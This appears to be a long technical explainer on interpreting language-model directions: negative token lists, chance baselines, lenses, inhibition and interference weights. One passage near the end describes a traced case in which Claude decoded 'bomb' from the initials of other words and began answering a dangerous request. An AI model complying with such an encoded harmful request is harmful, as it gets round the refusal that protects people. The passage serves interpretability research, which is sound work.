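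Averaging differences helps less the more similar their directions are. If N directions of equal length have an average cosine of c with each other, the squared length of their average is (1 + (N − 1)c)/N times that of a single direction. The five differences in Phi-2 had cosines of 0.72–0.84, so averaging them would increase a common component's share of the squared length by only about 15–30% of its original value. A neuron or SAE feature has only one output direction, so averaging would require first finding other directions with the same meaning.

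### How real vocabularies depart from the simple model

The calculation assumed that all token vectors have the same length and that their effects are independent. Neither is true.

Tokens with longer vectors appear at the ends of the lists more often. Suppose one token's vector is twice as long as the others. An ordinary token enters the bottom ten only if its score is at least 3.55 standard deviations below zero. The longer token's scores vary twice as much, so it needs to be only half as many of its own standard deviations below zero. A random direction puts it in the bottom ten about 4% of the time, compared with 0.02% for an ordinary token. It would therefore appear on the negative lists of many unrelated features.

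Ranking tokens by cosine removes this advantage. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, first subtracted the average token vector and then divided each result by its length:

(uₜ − ū) / |uₜ − ū|

They found that dividing by length reduced the prominence of less interpretable tokens in GPT-2 Small. They centred the vectors first because this preserved statistical properties related to how likely the model is to generate each token. The cosine is a better guide than the dot product to what a direction is about. But the model's logits depend on the dot product, so the logit of a token with a long vector really does change more, and the dot product is the better guide to the size of that change.

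The cosine expected by chance also depends on whether the tokens are compared with a single direction or a subspace. Yamagiwa and colleagues studied attention heads, each of which writes to a 64-dimensional subspace in GPT-2 Small. A random vector has on average 64/768, or 8.3%, of its squared length in such a subspace, which is equivalent to a cosine of 0.29. A cosine that large with a single direction would be far beyond chance. When the team compared heads with each other, they used random subspaces as the reference.

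Poorly trained "glitch tokens" are an extreme version of the length problem, and they can distort summary statistics as well as lists. If 50,256 effects follow a normal distribution and the effect on one glitch token lies 30 standard deviations from the mean, the kurtosis rises from 3 to about 18. A researcher using kurtosis to find meaningful directions would select this direction because of a single token, which is why Avrahamy and colleagues masked such tokens.

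Masking and cosines do not deal with the frequency direction, along which the unembedding orders tokens from rare to common. Liu and colleagues found that this direction explains between 75% and 92% of the variance in log token frequency, depending on the model, which is far more than chance would produce. For Llama 3.2 1B, they fitted a direction with 2,048 adjustable numbers to about 90,000 tokens. It explains 86% of the variance, whereas a direction fitted to random token vectors would explain about 2%. The frequency direction is absent in untrained models and appears early in training.

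Even a slight tilt along this direction can determine which tokens come last. Suppose a feature's effects are mostly random, but average half a standard deviation below zero for the rarer half of the vocabulary and half a standard deviation above zero for the more common half. The two groups overlap so much that a histogram might not show the difference. But among the very lowest tokens, the tilt would make those from the rarer half outnumber the others by about 50 to 1, although chance would still determine which rare tokens appeared.

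The same applies to any other large division of the vocabulary. In the larger Llama models, Liu and colleagues found that whole words and word fragments form separate branches, each ordered by frequency. A feature that raises whole words slightly more than fragments would have fragments at the bottom of its list. This could be why the Llama feature that raises "nevertheless" and "nonetheless" has "itas", "sice" and "ulumi" among its lowest tokens, even though the sizes of the effects look like noise.

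Centring the unembedding doesn't solve this problem, because it preserves the differences between tokens, including the order from rare to common. One can instead remove the frequency direction from the feature before projecting it, or compare the feature with random directions that are similarly aligned with the frequency direction.

### Related tokens move together

Similar tokens often have similar vectors, so even the tokens that a random direction suppresses most can share a theme. If two token vectors have a cosine of ρ, the effects of random directions on the two tokens have a correlation of ρ. Suppose two spellings of a word have a cosine of 0.7, and a random direction suppresses one of them more than any other token in GPT-2's vocabulary. The other spelling then has about a 20% chance of being among the ten most suppressed tokens, compared with 0.02% for an unrelated token.

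A list that contains "School", "SCHOOL" and "schools" is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than three. The same effect could explain some of the patterns that students found in random vectors in the 2022 study by Geva and colleagues.

Simulation is a more reliable way to set a baseline than formulas that assume independent tokens. The simplest version projects thousands of random directions onto the model's real unembedding, which takes account of similar tokens, unequal lengths and glitch tokens. But directions that are equally likely to point anywhere rarely tilt as much towards token frequency as real features might. To reproduce this too, one can match the random directions to the real ones:

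1. Calculate the covariance matrix C of the real directions, such as all the features in one SAE.
2. Find a matrix A for which A · Aᵀ = C.
3. Draw a vector z of independent standard normal values and use A · z, plus the average of the real directions, as a random direction.
4. Apply the same centring, masking and ranking to the random and real directions.
5. Count how often a random direction gives a result as extreme as the real one.

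The result can be the lowest cosine, the skewness, or the number of bottom tokens that belong to some group. If 300 of 10,000 random directions give a result at least as extreme as the real direction's, chance would produce such a result about 3% of the time. This baseline may be too strict, because the covariance also reflects what the model has learned. If many features in an SAE concern years, the random directions will often move year tokens together, and a real year-suppressing feature will stand out less. Comparing a feature with both kinds of random direction shows how much of its list depends on tendencies it shares with other features.

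### Which measurements training changes

An untrained model is another baseline, because it has the same structure as the trained model but random weights. The effects of trained neurons have heavier tails than this baseline. Avrahamy and colleagues tracked the output weights of neurons in OLMo 2 7B over 4 trillion tokens of training. At the start, the effects of a typical neuron had almost the same kurtosis as a normal distribution. The median kurtosis rose sharply early in training, most of all in layers 15–20 and the final layers.

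However, training changes the unembedding as well as the neurons, and unequal token lengths alone raise kurtosis. For a random direction, the expected kurtosis is approximately

3 × average of |uₜ|⁴ / (average of |uₜ|²)²

If half the tokens had vectors of length 1 and half of length 2, the kurtosis would be about 4.1, so a kurtosis of 4 in a trained model is not necessarily a sign of meaning. The differences between layers are better evidence, because all layers share the same unembedding. Neurons already tied to a single concept also have unusually high kurtosis for their layers, which is better evidence too. But none of these results shows that the negative tail in particular has a meaning.

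Automatic labels are much worse at distinguishing trained models from random ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. For each of 100 features per SAE, a Llama model wrote a label based on the texts that activated the feature, then used the label to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated it. The labels scored about as well for many of the random models as for the trained ones. As a control, the team gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell close to chance.

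Features learned from a random network can have accurate labels because the network still processes the same token in similar ways each time. An SAE can then learn a feature that fires on one word, and "fires on this word" describes it correctly. But Heap and colleagues found that features of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while features of random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few. The label scores also separated trained from random models better when the models were small, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap for one-layer models.

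These scores concern what activates a feature, so they don't directly test its negative list, the tokens it lowers. They do show that a convincing label on a Neuronpedia page is not a reason to trust the negative list beside it. A good baseline for the lists would be the study's random model that has the trained embedding and unembedding but randomised layers in between. The lists for an SAE trained on that model would reflect the trained unembedding but nothing the layers learned. If its features had readable negative lists about as often as features of the trained model, readable lists would be poor evidence of learned suppression.

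### The same distinction through different tokens

If a token is on a list because of what a model computes, we might expect it to be on the list from a second model trained the same way. Tuomi tested this with five versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random starting weights. Four pairs of prompts contrasted a wonderful film with a terrible one, hot metal with cold, tomorrow with yesterday, and French with Japanese. For each model and pair, Tuomi projected the difference between the two prompts.

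Two top-ten lists typically shared only one or two tokens. The average overlap, which is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across the two lists, was 0.08. For the contrast between hot and cold, most of the leading tokens were fragments such as "ter" and "ps". Only the French contrast was fairly consistent, with "Alger" on the list in all five models.

The underlying distinctions were much more stable than the token lists. In all 20 combinations of model and contrast, the direction raised words chosen to represent one side above words chosen to represent the other. If the signs were random and independent, this would happen about once in a million. The 20 results are not fully independent, because they all used the same four pairs of prompts, but the difference in stability is still large.

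The overlap of 0.08 is low for interpreting particular tokens, but it is above chance, since two random lists of ten tokens from Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 would almost never share one. Some of the overlap may come from the shared meaning, and some from tokens that appear at the ends of many lists because their vectors are long.

The published lists for this test show only the positive side, and the directions come from contrasts that a person designed. The specific tokens on an SAE feature's negative list are unlikely to be more stable, because the feature is trained to reconstruct activations and no second prompt defines its negative end. A fair test would match features between models by the texts that activate them, then compare the tokens they lower, both individually and in groups.

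The projection method can also add variation. Some lenses, unlike the plain vocabulary projection, are fitted to a collection of texts. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) reports that two lenses that differ only in those texts can give different tokens for the same hidden state. A token that appears with only one version of a lens may reflect the lens more than the model.

### Naming the token in advance

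Most of the difficulty with negative lists comes from searching the whole vocabulary and then explaining whatever is at the bottom. A researcher who predicts a token before looking can count a cosine much closer to zero as evidence. In GPT-2 Small, a random direction has a cosine below −0.06 with a given token 5% of the time, but its lowest cosine across all 50,257 tokens is usually about −0.15. A cosine of −0.10 is therefore good evidence if the token was chosen in advance, but no evidence if it was picked from the bottom of the list.

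The gradients that train language models provide a case where theory predicts which token will come last. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, studied what happens when one trains a model to give a new answer to a prompt. Training works backwards from the error in the prediction. At the logits, the error is pₖ for each token k other than the new answer and pₜ − 1 for the new answer t, where p is the token's current probability. Multiplying by the unembedding gives the vector that passes back into the model:

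g = Σₖ pₖ uₖ − uₜ

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, and only the new answer has a negative overall coefficient. If the model currently gives almost all the probability to one other token, and the two tokens' vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between g and uₜ is −0.71, which is far more negative than chance would produce in the models above.

Katz and colleagues projected these vectors for 100 factual prompts and found the new answer near the bottom of the ranking, as predicted. When they trained GPT-2 Small to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", the lowest-ranked tokens included "Paris" and related words such as "Macron". Training subtracts the gradient from the weights, so the update promotes these tokens. To confirm this, the team wrote the new answer's token vector directly into one feed-forward layer of GPT-2 XL instead of using the gradient. This worked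 about as well as established editing methods for changing a single answer, but it carried over less well to rephrased prompts.

The signal was weaker where the vectors were close to zero, and rescaling them before the projection made the new answer stand out more. Rescaling is a useful check for any list of suppressed tokens. Multiplying a direction by a positive number can't change the token ranking in a plain dot product, but many versions of the logit lens also apply the model's final normalisation. That step can add a constant, which may dominate the result when the vector is very short.

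The copy suppression result in GPT-2 also met this stricter standard, because McDougall and colleagues predicted which token would be near the bottom of each list rather than interpreting whatever was there.

One can make the same kind of prediction about a group of tokens, but related tokens again provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose that a feature lowers 50 words for women by half a standard deviation each, which leaves none of them near the bottom ten. If the 50 effects were independent, their average would be 3.5 standard errors below zero, which is strong evidence. If each pair had a correlation of 0.3, the average would be only 0.9 standard errors below zero, which could easily happen by chance. Random directions may often produce high scores for groups of similar words, so the enrichment test that Bloom and Lin used needs a baseline from such directions.

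Nine of the ten lowest tokens for feature 2896 of GPT-2 Small fit the theme of gender, which would be extraordinarily unlikely if the tokens were independent. But "girls" and "sisters" probably have similar vectors, and Bloom and Lin noticed the theme only after looking through many features. Counting how often matched random directions produce nine related tokens would account for the similarity between vectors. Because the theme was noticed after the search, it also needs to be tested with a prediction about tokens that are not on the list, for example that the feature lowers "actress" and "queen" relative to "actor" and "king". The absence of these words from the bottom ten doesn't count against the prediction, because it shows only that the effect on them is smaller than the effect on the tenth token.

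## What a direction inhibits beyond its direct effect on tokens

A negative list can pass every test against chance and still misdescribe what its direction does when the model runs. Vocabulary projection multiplies a direction by the unembedding, ignoring any layers in between. This is a good approximation for a head such as L10H7, whose effect on the logits is mostly direct. For a direction in an early or middle layer, most of the effect may come from how later layers respond. Part of that response may be the inhibition of other components, which can then change the logits.

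### What the projection leaves out

Suppose someone adds a small vector d to the residual stream at some layer. The stream carries d unchanged to the end, and the layers on the way also react to it. The final stream changes by about d + Md, where the matrix M describes how the later layers react on that particular text. Before the final rescaling, the logit of token t therefore changes by

uₜ · d + uₜ · Md

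Vocabulary projection gives only the direct effect, uₜ · d. If that is −0.3 for some token and the later layers contribute +0.8, the token's logit rises by 0.5 even though it is on the negative list. M also differs from text to text, so the same direction can lower a token's logit in one text and raise it in another.

The final rescaling matters even for a direction in the last layer. The model divides the final stream x by a factor S that is proportional to its length |x|. Adding d changes S as well as x, so the logit ℓₜ changes by

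(uₜ · d)/S − ℓₜ · (x · d)/|x|²

Adding a direction d to the residual stream x can suppress tokens by making x longer, because the final normalization then shrinks all the logits. The usual projection of d onto the token vectors misses this effect. If (x · d)/|x|² is 0.01, a token with a logit of 20 loses about 0.2, even when d is perpendicular to that token's vector. Entropy neurons lower the model's confidence in this way.

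A direction can change which earlier tokens an attention head attends to, or switch off a feature in a later layer. Neither effect will appear as a group of related words at one end of a list of tokens ranked by the direction's direct effect on them.

### Directions that work but have unreadable lists

The function vectors in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) have strong, specific effects but meaningless token lists. A function vector makes a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. Nadaf built each one by applying the difference-in-means method to last-token activations, comparing 15 prompts that contained worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, with 15 that contained none. Nadaf then added multiples of the vector to the stream on new prompts. The study covered 12 tasks and six models with 7–9 billion parameters, namely the base and chat versions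 of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral.

In some models, the vectors for past tenses, plurals and Spanish translation made the model answer correctly more than 90% of the time, but the 50 tokens that such vectors raised most included fragments like "deo", "aber", "aday" and "oman". On average, only 0.3–3.5% of the top 50 tokens, depending on the model, were correct answers to any question in the task. The vector for naming capitals is the same for every country, so it couldn't single out "Paris", but it could have raised the names of capitals as a group. The vector for naming a word's first letter came closest to raising its answers as a group, since its top tokens were mostly single characters.

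Nadaf concludes that function vectors carry an instruction that later layers execute. Consistent with this, the best place to add them for capitals in the base version of Llama was on average between layers 6 and 7 of 32, which leaves about 25 layers to compute the answer.

Nadaf also compared steering with the logit lens. For each task-model pair, steering counted as working if more than 10% of the answers were correct. The lens counted as working if, at its best layer, it ranked the answer among the top ten tokens more than 10% of the time.

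| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find it | 10 | 1 |

The ten cases in the lower left include capitals in base Llama, where steering reached 88.0% and the lens only 5.6%. This gap is less striking than it looks, because Nadaf applied the lens to the model without steering. The 5.6% came from the last layer, where the lens shows the model's own prediction, so the unsteered model rarely considered the capital a likely next token. A steered answer also counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens had to find it in the first. When Nadaf applied the lens after steering, it still found at most 7.8% of the capitals. If the model had been about to write "Paris" as its next token, the lens would have found it in the last layer, so many answers probably came at least one token later. The unreadable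 lists of the vectors themselves are better evidence than this table.

Later layers also processed the vectors differently across models. In the chat version of Mistral, steering for object colours raised the share of answers recoverable with the lens from 1.2% to 91.8%. In the Llama and Gemma cases where the lens had failed, steering changed its readings very little.

Nadaf reports only the top of each ranking, but there is no reason to expect the bottom to be clearer. If the tokens at the bottom share no theme, that is not evidence that the direction has no effect or inhibits nothing.

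### How many features have a readable output

Function vectors may be unusual, since researchers build them to carry a task. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured how many SAE features write recognisable tokens. They counted a feature as readable if the ten tokens it raised most had similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its effect was concentrated on a few of its top 100 tokens. On average across layers, 24.0% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B were readable. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share was close to zero in the early layers and over 50% in the last layer.

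These percentages depend on Liu and Deng's cut-offs. They set each one to pass half the features in a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so "about a quarter" is not a natural count of meaningful features. The trend across layers is more reliable, because it hardly changed when they moved the cut-offs. The spelling test also excludes features that raise words related only in meaning, so Feature 2896 of GPT-2 Small, which raises men's names and titles, would probably fail. Any feature whose only coherent group is at the bottom of its ranking would probably fail too, because none of the tests covers that end.

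In Llama, early-layer features that did not raise or lower a readable set of tokens were often activated by one. Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's encoder vector by the model's input embedding to find which tokens activate it. These tokens formed coherent groups in the early layers, but almost never after the first third of the model. The tokens that activate such an early feature describe it better than those it raises or lowers.

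To check that readable lists predict real effects, the pair removed 100 readable features per layer from texts that activated them strongly. As a control for each one, they removed an unreadable feature that was active at the same position and had an equally long direction. Removing the readable feature had the larger effect on the logit of its top token in 88–100% of comparisons. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02–0.13 for the controls. They measured the size of the change but not its sign, and only for the top token, so the result doesn't directly show that negative lists predict real effects.

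Liu and Deng then looked at what features do to attention. A head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position, and a feature's direction can change either. Leaving out normalisation, the score between feature i in the query and feature j in the key is

sᵢⱼ = (W_Q dᵢ) · (W_K dⱼ) / √n

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices and n is the length of the query vector. A softmax turns the scores into shares of attention, so only differences between scores matter, just as with logits. Llama's average scores were negative in nearly every layer, but this doesn't mean that its features mostly inhibit attention. Since the shares add up to 1, a feature that draws attention to one position must take it away from others.

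Some features concentrated more than 95% of a head's simulated attention on ten other features. When Liu and Deng removed such features from real texts, the attention typically changed at least 43 times as much as when they removed matched controls. A feature could affect attention this way even if both of its token lists were unreadable.

### Lenses that allow for later layers

The tuned lens is meant to correct the projection using a learned matrix A and constant vector b for each layer. Training chooses them so that applying the unembedding to Ah + b, where h is the residual stream at that layer, matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The constant b does not change the effect of adding a direction d, so the estimated effect on token t becomes uₜ · Ad.

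The translation reflects correlations, so it may differ from what the later layers do. If the stream contains "France" whenever the model later predicts "Paris", the lens can learn to turn "France" into "Paris". Anthropic's researchers found that the lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer and miss the steps in between.

Nadaf used a restricted tuned lens that can stretch and shift each dimension of the stream but cannot mix dimensions. For this check, Nadaf counted 14 cases in which steering worked and the logit lens failed, rather than the ten in the table, and the tuned lens found the answer in only one. In the function vectors' own lists, the average share of correct answers rose only from 1.8% to 2.3%. A small neural network did better, recovering the answer from the unsteered activations in five of the ten cases. Nadaf also trained a second network on shuffled answers as a control.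 For object colours, the real network had the right colour in its top ten 82–88% of the time, but so did the control, because there are few colours to choose from.

The Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures responses instead of correlations. Its matrix for layer ℓ is

J = average of ∂x_final / ∂x_ℓ

The Jacobian lens gives the effect of a direction d on token t as uₜ · Jd, where uₜ is the token's unembedding vector and J is the Jacobian averaged over a thousand texts. Replacing J with the identity matrix gives the ordinary logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last few layers and diverge in earlier ones. In the first third of a model, the Jacobian lens is mostly unreadable too.

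Anthropic's researchers tested the lens by swapping its directions inside the model. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model named it. When they replaced the lens's direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The team also split ordinary concept vectors into a part made of the lens's token directions and a remainder. The token part typically made up only 6–7% of a vector's variance, but swapping it worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for a change of the same size to the remainder. So the token part largely controls what the model can report, and the other 93% or so must serve purposes that a list of tokens wouldn't show.

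The lens is less useful for interpreting negative lists. The paper describes activations using only positive amounts of each token's direction, so it gives no meaning to the tokens at the bottom. Averaging can also hide inhibition. If a direction raises a token by 1 in half of all texts and lowers it by 1 in the rest, its average effect on that token is zero.

The Jacobian lens also did worse than the logit lens in an independent test on GPT-2, which measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium, and the two nearly tied at the remaining layer. Fitting the Jacobian lens's matrix to 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference. The Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting later tokens, which is closer to its purpose.

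Token frequency complicated the comparison. In the final step, both lenses add the same token-specific constant to each token's score, and this constant had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. A lens can rank the right token high just because it is common. At the earliest layer, removing the constant moved the right token's median rank from 43 to 910 for the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer without the constant, so frequency doesn't explain its failure. A variant that kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries appeared to do better at seven layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, and they were generic ones such as commas and spaces.

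This test doesn't refute Anthropic's results, because ranking the next token favours a lens that skips ahead, and GPT-2 is far smaller than Claude. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. But there is no evidence yet that the Jacobian lens would improve the lists for GPT-2's features. When projecting a single direction, it is also better to leave out the constant, which is the same for every direction and would push rare tokens towards the bottom.

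### Neurons that respond to something missing

None of these lenses shows which components a direction switches off. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied this kind of inhibition in image classifiers. They define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activity. Such a neuron needs two things: a negative weight from whatever detects the concept, and a positive source that keeps it active otherwise. For example,

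activity = max(0, s − 2c)

where s is the source and c the concept. With s = 1, the neuron has an activity of 1 when the concept is absent and 0 when it is present. Without the source it would always be silent, and the negative weight would have nothing to inhibit.

Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to detect whether an image contained a green pixel. The network learned a "no green" output with a positive weight from a channel that responds to red and blue, and a negative weight from one that responds to green. Standard methods explained this output by highlighting the red and blue pixels, because the images that activate it most contain no green to highlight.

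The team then tested larger classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each neuron or channel in the last layer before classification, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. The table shows the average activity with the patch added.

| Model | No patch | Random patch | Patch from the most activating images | Patch from the least activating images |
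|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In the first two models, the least activating patches reduced activity far more than the random patches, which measure the effect of covering a corner with something out of place. Some drop was likely because the team had chosen the least activating patches for their low activity, but those patches came from other images and still reduced activity in new ones. Patches of Leonbergers, another dog breed, inhibited some channels that support "Border Collie". This inhibition would help separate similar categories, but only a handful of examples suggest that it is used that way.

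Correcting a model's use of a feature's presence, but not its absence, can leave the model biased. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on images of skin lesions in which every benign case, and no malignant one, contained a colourful patch. A standard correction discouraged the model from using the patch as evidence for "benign". When the team put patches only on the malignant images, the model classified just 17% of them correctly, because it still treated a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. Penalising the use of both the patch's presence and its absence increased this to 43%. On images without patches, it raised overall accuracy from 77% to 81%, matching a model trained on unbiased data.

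### Features that inhibition has silenced

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. They used attribution graphs, which show the active features on one prompt and how strongly each contributes to the others and to the output. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question, and features that respond to familiar names inhibit this group. So the model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name.

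To confirm the inhibition, the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin. The "can't answer" features became less active, and the model quite consistently gave chess as his sport. Projecting the "known answer" features onto the output tokens would not have revealed this, because their role here is to suppress the "can't answer" features, and other features supply the sport.

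Researchers have found related directions in Gemma 2. Steering with them makes the chat model refuse questions about well-known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. The directions also inhibit the movement of information by disrupting attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the prompt.

Attribution graphs can show partial inhibition but tend to miss complete inhibition, because they contain only features that are active on the prompt. One feature's contribution to another is the source's activity times the weight between them. Suppose the default input to a "can't answer" feature is 1.5. If a familiar name subtracts 0.5, the feature has an activity of 1.0 and the graph shows a contribution of −0.5. If the name subtracts 2, the total is −0.5 and the feature is inactive, so the graph omits both the feature and the contribution that suppressed it.

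Comparing two prompts helps, because the "can't answer" features do appear in the graph for Batkin. But a feature may be missing from one graph only because it lacked input. Anthropic's researchers found such a case when Claude decoded the word "bomb" from the initials of other words and began to answer a dangerous request. The features for harmful requests were barely active. When the researchers artificially activated a feature for making bombs at that point, the harmful-request features became active and the model could refuse. They had been barely active because they lacked input, rather than because something inhibited them.

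The graphs can miss inhibition for two other reasons. First, the original version treats each head's attention as fixed, so it can't explain a feature that works by drawing attention away from a word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain where heads attend. Second, the features come from cross-layer transcoders, networks that learn to reproduce the outputs of a model's feed-forward layers. According to *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, the pressure to keep few features active leads these networks to skip features in the middle layers. The graph could therefore omit an inhibitor that was active in those layers.

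### Negative connections with no function

A negative weight between two features can be a side effect of limited space, so it doesn't establish that one feature's function is to inhibit the other. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain how this happens in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, which they describe as preliminary. When a model represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be perpendicular, and every overlap acts as a weight.

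The smallest example has three features in two dimensions, pointing 120 degrees apart. The model should only copy each feature to the output, so the ideal weights are 1 from each feature to itself and 0 to the others. But the cosine between any two directions is −0.5, so the actual weights are

| From / to | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

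Each of the three features, A, B and C, seems to inhibit the other two. When only A is active, B and C receive −0.5. A function then sets these negative values to zero, so the output is correct. When A and B are both active at 1, each comes out at 0.5. This adds little to the model's average error because such combinations are rare.

Olah and colleagues trained the same toy model twice from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. Checking whether a negative connection recurs across training runs can therefore help distinguish a useful connection from interference, though interference also became more regular in toy models trained for longer.

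*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found interference weights in a real one-layer transformer with 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight could only make predictions worse. Across a sample of all weights, a weight's size was a poor predictor of whether it helped or harmed the model's predictions.

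The paper compares two better measures. "Helpfulness" is the increase in loss when a weight is removed. It is close to a direct measure of the weight's importance, but it takes a lot of compute. "Effectiveness" takes less compute and, like Xu's measure, uses the variance of the weight's logit effects to estimate the change in predictions. Removing the 70% of weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only 0.01. Ranking by effectiveness worked far better than ranking by size for every family of weights except the negative weights from features to logits, which produce a feature's negative list.

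A possible reason is that successful suppression makes itself look unimportant. Suppose a feature reduces a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.01, which takes a logit change of −3.2. Effectiveness uses the probability after suppression, so it comes to about

½ × 0.01 × 0.99 × 3.2² ≈ 0.05

The actual KL divergence between the two predictions is about 0.18. The same problem affects another common filter, which discards connections between features that are never active together. An inhibitor that always silences its target is never active alongside it, so this filter would discard the clearest cases of inhibition along with the interference.

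### What each causal test can show

Distinguishing real inhibition from interference requires an intervention, and the choice of intervention matters. Suppose a target has a default input of 1.5, and each of two inhibitors subtracts 2 from it when active. On a text where both inhibitors are active, the target's total input is −2.5, so the target is inactive.

| Test | Total input to the target | Activity |
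|---|---|---|
| Remove one inhibitor | −0.5 | 0 |
| Remove both | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cut one inhibitor's path to the target | −0.5 | 0 |
| Activate one inhibitor on a text where neither is active | −0.5 | 0, down from 1.5 |

Ablation tests whether an inhibitor is necessary on a given text. If either of two inhibitors is enough to suppress the target, removing one changes nothing, and self-repair can also hide an effect. Ablating an inhibitor or a target where it is already inactive is uninformative. A positive result is easier to interpret if the researcher measures the target as well as the output. If removing a "known answer" feature makes the model say that it doesn't know, the ablation might have released a "can't answer" feature or removed the fact itself. Liu and Deng's controls, which use equally long directions active at the same position, help rule out general disruption.

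Patching a single path changes only what one component receives from another. It can show that the inhibition is direct, which ablation can't, but it misses any effect that travels by another route. Those effects can reverse the result of an experiment. Anthropic's researchers switched off features that mark the start of a sentence, just before Claude would have started to refuse the bomb request. With attention held fixed, the model mostly refused straight away, without first writing "However". When attention could respond, the model kept complying, because much of the features' influence passed through attention.

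The most direct test of whether an inhibitor can suppress its target is to activate the inhibitor and measure the target. This works even when several inhibitors are redundant, as in the last row of the table. The Batkin experiment and the patches in Hesse and colleagues' images are tests of this type. The target must already be active, or there is nothing to reduce. The test also shows what the inhibitor can do rather than what it usually does. Activating the source of an interference weight would also lower the target, so the researcher still needs to find ordinary texts where the inhibitor is active and removing it has an effect.

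The strength of the activation also matters. In the forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, strengthening features for Arabic worked at their normal level on one prompt but failed at twice that level, while on another prompt it still worked at twice the level. At three times the normal level or more, German, Spanish, Polish and Dutch words appeared. If a target is suppressed only at such levels, the cause may be a state that the model never enters by itself. Subtracting an SAE feature's direction from the model's activations on a text where the feature is inactive has the same drawback, since the feature's own activity can't fall below zero.
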